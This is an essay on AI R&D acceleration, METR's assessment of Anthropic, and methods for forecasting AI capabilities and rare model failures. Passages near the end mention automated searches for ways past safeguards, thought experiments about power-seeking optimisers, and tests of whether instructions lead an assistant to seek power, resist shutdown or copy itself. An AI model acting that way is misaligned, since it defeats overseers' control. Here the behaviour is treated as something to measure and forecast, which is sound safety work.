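AI could also speed up the research that improves it. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

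METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public case that AI progress has sped up depends on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. On that index, scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The estimate for Anthropic's models may be higher because the index understated the ability of its earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

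METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public has only METR's judgement and one index. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that its conclusions depended on missing evidence, and it adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

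#### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall pace would require a far larger speed-up for researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In her account, a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the company's methods. On a logarithmic scale their growth rates add up:

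total growth = growth in compute + growth in efficiency

Suppose compute and efficiency each contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, efficiency must contribute three, so it has to grow three times as fast as before. If efficiency had contributed twice as much as compute at the start, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast for total growth to double.

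Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' work. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the increase in the pace of efficiency gains, which requires four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she puts the necessary speed-up in researchers' work at perhaps tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

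The agreement between these figures only mildly supports them. Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate, so it can't confirm that estimate, and people may misjudge how much AI helps them. A controlled trial would be better evidence, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains why its trial with software developers stopped giving reliable results. AI from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down, while newer models appeared to speed them up. By then, some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to help with, so the trial probably understated the benefit.

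#### One acceleration or two?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's results in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, arguing that the company benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. Epoch's index for the whole industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because of OpenAI. The pace of Anthropic's models roughly doubled only in late 2025. If AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

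The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A late benefit from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic's scores on a new straight line, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make the line bend upwards. A year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

Some of the change may also have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule this out. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted well.

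A faster pace throws a forecast off by more each year, while a one-off jump throws it off by a fixed amount. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. A one-off gain of 10 points puts it eight months ahead of schedule, and it stays eight months ahead. If the pace doubles instead, the index is a year ahead after one year and two years ahead after two.

### A forecast that gave this less than 4%

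METR's assessment surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. Five days after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They inferred from the assessment that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been below 4% in their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions.

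The inferred speed-up also came five months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted, although in July progress overall had been about three-quarters as fast as the scenario predicted. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, because the companies had been saying much the same thing. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

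Lifland and colleagues then estimated when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
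| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the original model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If the acceleration was partly a late benefit from reinforcement learning, most of the dates are too early.

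The group has not settled on what its model got wrong. It considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, and called the analysis highly preliminary. One leading explanation involves AI that comes close to fully automating coding. The group also infers that recent points on Epoch's index added more to research speed than earlier ones did. A model with a constant gain per point would therefore have underestimated the acceleration, even if it had forecast the index correctly.

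The earliest date in the table also depends on research taste. In the typical run that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI had equalled the median human researcher's taste by September 2026. The direct evidence that AI has such judgement is weak, since models did badly on the METR tasks from November that depended on it. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

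If judgement lags behind, it could limit the acceleration. Suppose a researcher spends 20% of their time choosing what to try and 80% carrying it out. AI that makes the carrying out ten times as fast would speed up the research as a whole by a factor of about 3.6, and even instant execution could not raise this above 5. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

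## How should a numerical forecast allow for surprise?

Someone whose AI forecasts keep coming out too low can raise them, widen them, or both, and the two changes correct different mistakes. A well-calibrated forecaster who leaves a 10% chance at each end of an 80% interval can expect some outcomes to fall outside it, but has no reason to expect more above it than below. A forecaster who does expect more above it should adjust the interval now.

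One year's misses may still all be in the same direction, because a single new kind of model can raise many scores at once. That doesn't prove bias if the forecaster couldn't have known the direction beforehand.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Probability theory makes the point exact. Let H be a hypothesis and E a result that may or may not occur. Then:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

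A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. This rule is called "conservation of expected evidence".

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that time horizons are on a fast trend. The next model has an 80% chance of beating a certain mark if the trend is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, so its overall chance is 44%. If the model beats the mark, the probability of the fast trend rises to 73%. If the model misses it, the probability falls to 14%. Weighting 73% by 0.44 and 14% by 0.56 gives 40% again. The forecaster expects the result to change their mind a good deal, but can't say in which direction.

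Forecasters often break this rule. Someone who gives a probability of 40% today can't coherently be 90% sure of giving 70% by the summer, because that possibility alone would contribute 63 points (90% of 70) to the average, which is already more than 40. A forecaster can still expect many small revisions in one direction if a rare large revision in the other direction balances them. For example, someone waiting for a breakthrough may lower its probability slightly in every quiet month and raise it sharply when it comes.

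### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, when Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Anthropic had released it in November 2025, 13 months before the end of the forecast period. With steady doubling, the horizon at the end of 2026 would be:

h = 5 × 2^(13/d)

Here d is the doubling time in months. Forecasters have disagreed about it and changed their minds. Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates in April, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, after seeing METR's revised trend and several new models that kept up the fast pace (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

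| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 18 hours |
| 5.5 months | Kokotajlo and Lifland, before April | 26 hours |
| 4.5 months | Lifland, April | 37 hours |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo, April | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR, November | 61 hours |

Cotra's median of 24 hours implies a doubling time of about 5.7 months. Her range of 15 to 40 hours implies doubling times of about 8.2 to 4.3 months, so she gave only a 20% chance to one shorter than 4.3 months. Two weeks later, METR estimated a doubling time of 3 to 3.6 months for models released since 2024.

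Her starting point was also uncertain. On the tasks METR was using when she made the forecast, the upper end of the error margin for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the estimate (METR, 2026), or about 22 hours. A model that already existed might therefore have had nearly the horizon she expected at the end of the year.

In March Cotra revised her forecast after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, "if we could measure this". This was roughly what the recent trend implied from the new starting point, since a 12-hour horizon grows in ten months to 82 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months and to 128 hours if it doubles every 89 days.

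The revision was probably too high, at least as a forecast of what METR would report. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, which is inside her January range and far below 100. The comparison isn't quite fair to her, because METR used new tasks in November and she had been thinking of the old ones. The old tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can check her forecast against them.

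Plausible corrections don't raise the 27 hours to 100 either. ErnestScribbler found in METR's earlier data that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn 27 hours into 35 to 40. A consistent error in the human times, of the size he considered, could multiply the figure by 2.3, to 62 hours.

A consistent error of that kind matters less while the tasks stay the same, because it affects the starting and final values alike. It matters much more when the measuring organisation replaces its tasks, as METR was already planning to do. A forecaster can say in advance what will count if the tasks change, or add a separate allowance for it. Independent uncertainties combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares. Cotra's range corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 either way. Adding an independent error of a factor of 2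 widens this to about 2.3, or a range of roughly 10 to 56 hours.

### A mixture of trends is not their midpoint

At the start of 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have been unsure whether the old trend or the faster one would hold. One response is to forecast the midpoint between 18 and 61 hours, which is 33 hours on a logarithmic scale. The alternative is to keep both possibilities and give each a probability.

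Suppose each trend has a 50% chance of being right, and the outcome has about a two-thirds chance of landing within a factor of 1.35 of the right trend's prediction. The 80% interval for this mixture is 14 to 79 hours. A forecaster who instead applies the same spread to the midpoint of the two predictions gets an interval of 23 to 49 hours, which contains neither prediction. That forecaster also gives a 51% chance to a horizon between 27 and 41 hours, while the mixture gives that range only 9% because a horizon there would require both trends to be wrong.

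Todd thinks one of his two main mistakes was forecasting halfway between the old pace of progress and the new one. He often did this early in 2025 because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Progress stayed on the faster trend. He adds that he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would accelerate further. A mixture of the two trends would also have left out that possibility.

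The midpoint forecast can do better than the mixture. METR's figure of 27 hours fell in the gap between the two trends, where the midpoint forecast gives about three and a half times as much probability as the mixture. This is a poor test because the tasks changed, but it illustrates the risk of using a mixture with only two parts. People had argued for doubling times of 4, 4.5 and 5.5 months, and including them in the mixture would have filled much of the gap.

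A forecaster who uses a mixture of trends can also work out how far one new result should move the forecast. When Opus 4.6 appeared, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the old trend implied a horizon of 6.4 hours and the fast one 8.1. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an error margin of 5.3 to 66. If the error is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 12 is only about 1.3 times as likely on the fast trend as on the old one. A forecaster who had given the fast trend a 50% chance should have raised that to about 57%. This somewhat understates the evidence, because both models attempted the same tasks and their estimates shared some of the error. Even so, chance probably explains part of why the estimate was above both trends, and a forecast that starts from 12 hours carries that error forward. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, starting from the two ends of the error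 margin gives forecasts of 36 hours and about 450 hours for the end of the year.

METR's horizon estimates also changed when it revised its own analysis. In early March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR warned that the results depended more and more on such analytical choices as models came close to solving all of its tasks.

The weights should also depend on what someone is forecasting. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, so the faster trend should get less weight for work that computers can't easily check. It calls for caution even in programming, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so some of the rapid growth between them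 may have come from passing through this range, a gain that later models can't repeat.

### Reading low scores

Todd's other mistake was to think about low benchmark scores in percentage points. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Doubling percentages stops working as scores rise, since nothing can double from 60%. Odds avoid the problem:

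odds = p / (1 − p)

A score of 50% corresponds to odds of 1. Doubling the odds repeatedly raises the score to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%. Each doubling adds fewer percentage points near the top and bottom of the scale than in the middle. Many capability indexes use an item-response formula with this pattern, in which a steady rise in ability multiplies the odds by a constant factor.

The mistake is clear on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened in late 2024, about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

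| Period | Rise in percentage points | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to the end of 2025 | 39 | 5.1 |
| End of 2025 to September 2026 | 53 | 4.5 |

Extending the first year's rise in percentage points for another nine months gives a forecast of about 70% for September 2026. Extending the doublings in the odds gives about 91%. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. That implies the odds would double about six times in four years, or one and a half times a year, but they actually doubled at a rate of five or six times a year.

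The calculation makes the method look better than it is, because the result depends on where the forecaster starts. Epoch AI gives the score as 24% after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. About four of the first year's five doublings therefore came with that one announcement, and only about one came in the following twelve months. Someone who measured the trend from o3 would have predicted about 55% for September 2026. Using odds makes gains at different score levels comparable, but the gains can still come at an uneven rate.

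The scores must also cover the same questions. The 2025 figure covers FrontierMath's original three tiers of difficulty, but Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier in the summer of 2025. If the 94% included fourth-tier questions, it would understate progress on the original ones. If Epoch AI had dropped faulty questions between the two scores, some of the rise would not be progress. Low scores are also imprecise. On a test of 300 questions, a score of 2% means six right answers, so luck could easily change the odds by half a doubling or more.

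Odds also mislead when the real ceiling is below 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, and the models it has run have together solved 87% of the problems. If the ceiling is 90%, forecasters should replace 1 − p with 0.9 − p in the odds. The median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025 was only 7 points above the actual score, but with that ceiling its odds were more than two doublings too high. Some participants in the same survey predicted scores on RE-Bench above 1.82, which is the average of the highest scores theoretically possible on its tasks.

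### Intervals that are too narrow

People can be overconfident even when they are unsure which way progress will go. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked visitors to his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, giving 90% intervals for quantities such as the value of the leading AI companies. Before any of those dates arrived, Carlini (2025) showed that many answers had to be wrong. One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The intervals were so narrow and far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them.

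If the respondents had been well calibrated, about 90% of their intervals across all the questions would contain the truth. One question can fall short of that by chance, but Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout. On the programming question, a range of "0 to 100" was certain to contain the truth. Some respondents gave an upper limit below 50%, although he thought OpenAI's o1 would probably already have beaten half the competitors. A few put the value of the most valuable AI company between $300 billion and $500 billion. Another gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion, which Carlini praised.

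On two questions, the people who expected little to happen were the more overconfident ones. People who thought a training run might cost tens of billions of dollars gave much wider ranges than those who were sure it would stay below a billion. Nearly everyone who allowed for a disaster with a million deaths or a trillion dollars of damage also allowed for no damage at all.

Carlini's respondents were readers of his site and had nothing at stake. Some groups do much better over a single year. The AI Digest participants' 80% intervals, for example, contained the outcome slightly more than three-quarters of the time.

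### What a bad interval costs

Telling people to widen their intervals invites the opposite error, since a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion is almost sure to be right and of little use. A scoring rule can balance the two. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − a, the interval score is:

score = (u − l) + (2/a) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

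Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, a is 0.2, so each unit of distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds ten times as much to the score as a unit of width. This scoring rule is "proper", meaning forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe.

The table shows the average result for a forecaster who predicts a time horizon and measures everything in doublings. These results apply if the forecaster's median is right on average and outcomes follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of one doubling.

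| Width of the 80% interval | How often it contains the outcome | Cost of width | Cost of misses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the right width | 25% | 0.64 | 5.18 | 5.82 |
| Half | 48% | 1.28 | 3.16 | 4.44 |
| Right | 80% | 2.56 | 0.95 | 3.51 |
| Double | 99% | 5.13 | 0.03 | 5.16 |

An interval twice as wide as it should be scores worse than one that is half as wide as it should be. An interval with the right width that sits one doubling too low scores just as badly, with an average of 5.34, and doubling its width doesn't improve the score. A forecaster whose past forecasts were too low should therefore move the interval up before widening it.

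Cotra's forecasts show how a large revision can worsen a score. For a 60% interval, the multiplier on a miss is 5 instead of 10. Her January range of 15 to 40 hours is 1.4 doublings wide, so with an outcome of 27 hours it scores 1.4. She gave no range in March, but one of the same proportions around 100 hours would run from about 63 to 167 and would score 7.5. If the outcome had been 100 hours, the January range would have scored 8.0, so failing to revise can hurt the score as much as revising too far.

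Forecasters can also use scoring rules to choose between statistical models. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's usual method, which fits a separate slope for each AI system, with a version that gives all systems the same slope. On data held back from the fitting, the shared-slope version scored better on 11 of 12 measures, and Nguyen and Fithian's own more flexible models scored better still.

For yes-or-no events, forecasters can use the logarithmic score, which is −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happened, so lower is better. Before METR's assessment of Anthropic, even the most aggressive model of Lifland and colleagues put the probability of the speed-up they later inferred at less than 4%. If an event occurs, a 4% forecast scores 4.6 bits and a 20% forecast scores 2.3 bits. If it doesn't occur, the 20% forecast scores only 0.26 bits worse than the 4% forecast. Raising such forecasts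 from 4% to 20% therefore improves the average score if the events happen more than about one time in ten.

A forecaster can make this adjustment without inventing a number for each event, by giving some probability w to the model itself being wrong:

P = (1 − w) × P(model) + w × P(if the model is wrong)

If the chance that the model is wrong, w, is 10%, and the event has an even chance of happening in that case, a 4% forecast becomes 8.6%. The forecaster can check w against the record by counting how often events happened to which the model had assigned very low probabilities.

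### Trends, crowds and experts

A fitted trend is usually the best place to start when the quantity has a long record. Of the benchmarks they forecast, AI Digest's participants were furthest off on Cybench, where many had ignored the trend. The trend needs a sensible scale, though, and enough data to show a slope. METR tested straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic growth on models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the others. METR doesn't try to fit an S-shaped curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would give very different ceilings for the fitted curve. The record therefore gives almost no information about when growth will stop.

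Extrapolation fails when a trend's slope changes. Many of AI Digest's participants predicted revenue by assuming it would grow two- or threefold a year, just before it grew nearly fivefold. Extrapolation also fails when people apply a trend to a quantity it doesn't measure. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario implies time horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google see in their own work. Some of that gap comes from how he makes the comparison, but someone could still forecast METR's chart correctly and misjudge what agents do in an office.

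Combining many people's forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person. It can't remove errors they have in common. If each of n forecasters has a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the typical error of their average is:

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

When r is 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error to 74% of s, and averaging 400 reduces it only to 71%. So a large survey of people who read the same newsletters and charts may be little more accurate than a small one. The median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was decades too late on famous mathematics problems.

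The method of combining people's forecasts also matters. If one person's interval is 15 to 22 hours and another's is 50 to 75, averaging the ends gives about 33 to 49, a range that neither person considers likely. Pooling their full distributions keeps both possibilities, just as a mixture of trends does. Pooling would also have removed much of the overconfidence in Carlini's survey, because his respondents disagreed far more than one would expect from their individual intervals.

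Expert judgement is most useful where there is no trend to extend, or where someone knows of a change that hasn't yet reached the data. Its weakness is that a good argument for expecting a change doesn't establish how large it will be. Greenblatt had thought that heavy investment in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. The investment came, along with several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but there was no very large jump. A forecaster who had also raised their estimate because AI forecasts are usually too low would have missed by more.

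For some events, forecasters have little to go on except judgement. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, told her this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, she again thought 10% was about right because, for the first time, she saw no solid trend she could extend to rule out full automation by then. She still considered it much more likely over the following three to five years.

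## How can anyone prepare for abilities that nobody has listed?

A forecaster can adjust a median or widen an interval only for something they have thought to forecast. Abilities that nobody asked about don't affect anyone's score, so someone could get a perfect score on a hundred questions about benchmarks without ever considering the most important development of the year. Writing the question afterwards doesn't help, because by then everyone knows the answer.

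Forecasters can partly allow for unlisted abilities by estimating how likely one is to appear. For example, they could estimate the probability that, within a year, some developer will restrict a model because of an ability missing from an agreed list. Judges can settle that question if they decide beforehand what counts as missing. A government could learn from the forecast how often to expect such surprises, but not what to look for.

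Comparing lists gives a rough idea of how much people are missing. Suppose two researchers separately list dangerous abilities that AI might develop. One lists 20, the other lists 15, and ten are on both lists. The second researcher thought of half the abilities on the first list. If the second researcher was equally likely to think of any other ability, the second list contains about half of all the abilities, so the total is about 30. The two lists contain 25 different abilities, so about five are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. For AI the estimate is probably too low, because researchers who read the same papers tend to overlook the same things.

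### Reasoning from several starting points

The latest models show only what AI can already do, so in early 2022 Steinhardt suggested reasoning from several starting points, which he called anchors, to think of more possibilities. He gave each anchor a rough weight. The table adds examples, chosen with hindsight, of what forecasters could have foreseen and missed by using each one.

| Starting point | Weight | Could have suggested | Would have missed |
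|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI systems | 4 | Lower loss and higher scores on existing tests | Few-shot learning, before any model had it |
| Complex systems, such as brains and economies | 3 | Frequent qualitative changes, and groups that behave unlike their members | Which changes would come, and when |
| Thought experiments, such as ideal optimisers | 2 | Exploiting loopholes and seeking reward | Hostility after training on insecure code |
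| Humans | 0.3 | Using tools, and leaving problems to others in a team | Competition mathematics before folding laundry |

Steinhardt used humans as a guide, looking for things that people did well and AI did badly. His examples were using tools such as search engines, learning a subject from one reading of a textbook, and planning over months. Agents have since become much better at using tools and working through long tasks. He acknowledged that the comparison didn't show how quickly such abilities would arrive.

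An ideal optimiser is an imaginary system that pursues its objective perfectly. If its objective is to produce probable text, it has no reason to be truthful, so it will repeat popular falsehoods. It will also seek power if power makes almost any goal easier to reach. This reasoning leaves out nearly everything about how neural networks learn. Steinhardt noted that early thought experiments involved one AI far ahead of all other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

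He also asked what would happen if an agent did most of its learning while working, from the material in front of it, instead of during training. Training might then shape the agent's behaviour less, and the change could come suddenly because learning from context is fast. The scenario is useful even to developers who doubt it will happen, because it suggests testing whether an agent's behaviour drifts during a long task.

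The weights are hard to defend. One reader objected that they mean little without a particular question, since future AI will resemble humans in some ways and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that the right weights depend on the question. He gave humans only 3% of the total weight because they are a single example, but the comparison has turned out to be more useful than that would suggest. His rule for using the three main starting points may be more helpful. If an idea came from one of them and he couldn't firmly rule it out after an hour's thought, he gave it at least a 30% chance of eventually gaining support from the other two.

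### Can AI forecasters help?

People need a lot of time to list possibilities and estimate their probabilities, but AI can now do both quickly. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

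Metaculus runs a similar comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference chance could easily explain. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters made the combined forecast worse.

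The claim of parity on ForecastBench is open to doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it must estimate how well they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with just a climate database. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objection is relevant to unlisted abilities. Its clients ask about new situations with little data, and an ability nobody has seen before is an extreme case.

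*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year at 5%. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. One such miss proves little, and Alexander adds that some experts don't think AI progress is a special problem for forecasters. But the miss fits the wider record of underestimates that Todd describes. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, which they can't do for an unprecedented ability.

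Preparing for an ability also requires conditional forecasts, such as how much harm would follow if a model had the ability and its developer restricted access. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) warns that even people with good records on AI's technical progress have done worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, which will increasingly shape how AI develops.

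AI systems that make forecasts may therefore help more by writing questions than by answering them. A system could propose thousands of possible abilities, and people could test for the most worrying ones. Its list would still depend heavily on what people have already written, so it might miss many of the same abilities that people miss.

### Testing without a list

Testers can find an ability without having predicted it. They can try a model on a wide range of work, let specialists from many fields explore it freely, and watch what a small group of users does with it before a general release. They also need good elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to find the most a model can do.

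Testers can miss even an ability they are looking for if they elicit it poorly. In a 2024 review of its testing, Anthropic (2026) found that some evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and began to track such gaps.

Automation lets developers search more thoroughly. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that could find ways past its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders its bug bounty programme rewards for doing so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached this goal in October, almost three months early. However, the goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and a better search for a known danger doesn't necessarily reveal unknown ones.

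Tests before release also don't always predict real-world behaviour, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. One reason is that people use a model far more often than developers can test it. A model with a 0.3% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, but it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

### Estimating rare behaviour from a small sample

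*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in testing. A model's answers vary, so a request it usually refuses may occasionally succeed. The researchers measured this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each request in a test set. Even when every answer is harmless, these probabilities show how close the model came to failing.

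The riskiest requests matter most, so the method looks only at the top of the distribution. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it approximately follows this rule:

−log Q(n) = K × n^(−c)

K and c are positive constants. The formula plots as a straight line on suitable logarithmic scales. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extended it to the number of requests expected after release.

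Suppose one request in 100 has more than a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-10,000 chance. On a logarithmic scale, the second probability is two-thirds as far below certainty as the first. If each further tenfold increase in requests reduces that distance by the same proportion, the riskiest of 10,000 requests should elicit a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could make this forecast after testing only 1,000 requests, none of which had produced a harmful answer.

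The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests they measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling many full answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands, though mostly for very small probabilities. Underestimates are usually the worse error in a safety warning, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

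Jones and colleagues also tested whether any of 100,000 different instructions for an AI assistant would lead it to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The model chose between two actions in each scenario. They predicted the highest probability of a harmful choice with an average error of 5 percentage points, which rose to 14 when no instruction in the test sample had made the harmful choice more likely than not. A model's choices in such scenarios may not match what it does in open-ended work.

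Even if every request is very unlikely to succeed, the total risk can be high. With a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance, the probability of at least one success is 63%.

Like the methods developers use to predict a new model's abilities, this one requires someone to name the behaviour first. The test requests must also resemble later ones, but attackers change their approach and users find new purposes for a model. Jones and colleagues didn't test such changes, and they extrapolated over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, far short of the billions that a popular model receives. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took a related approach, using 30% of 7,725 requests to forecast the risk from the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but they covered only about 2.3 times as many requests as the test set.

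### Safety margins

Developers and governments can also set a warning level below the point at which an ability becomes dangerous, test for it regularly, and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches it. The time this gives them, in the worst case, is:

warning time = d × log₂(danger level / warning level) − test interval

Suppose the warning level is a time horizon one quarter as long as the dangerous one. The time horizon must then double twice to reach the dangerous level, which takes 2d, where d is the ability's doubling time. A model may pass the warning level just after a test, so the time left to prepare may be shorter by up to the interval between tests.

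| Doubling time | Warning with tests every 6 months | Warning with tests every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 months | 4.2 months |

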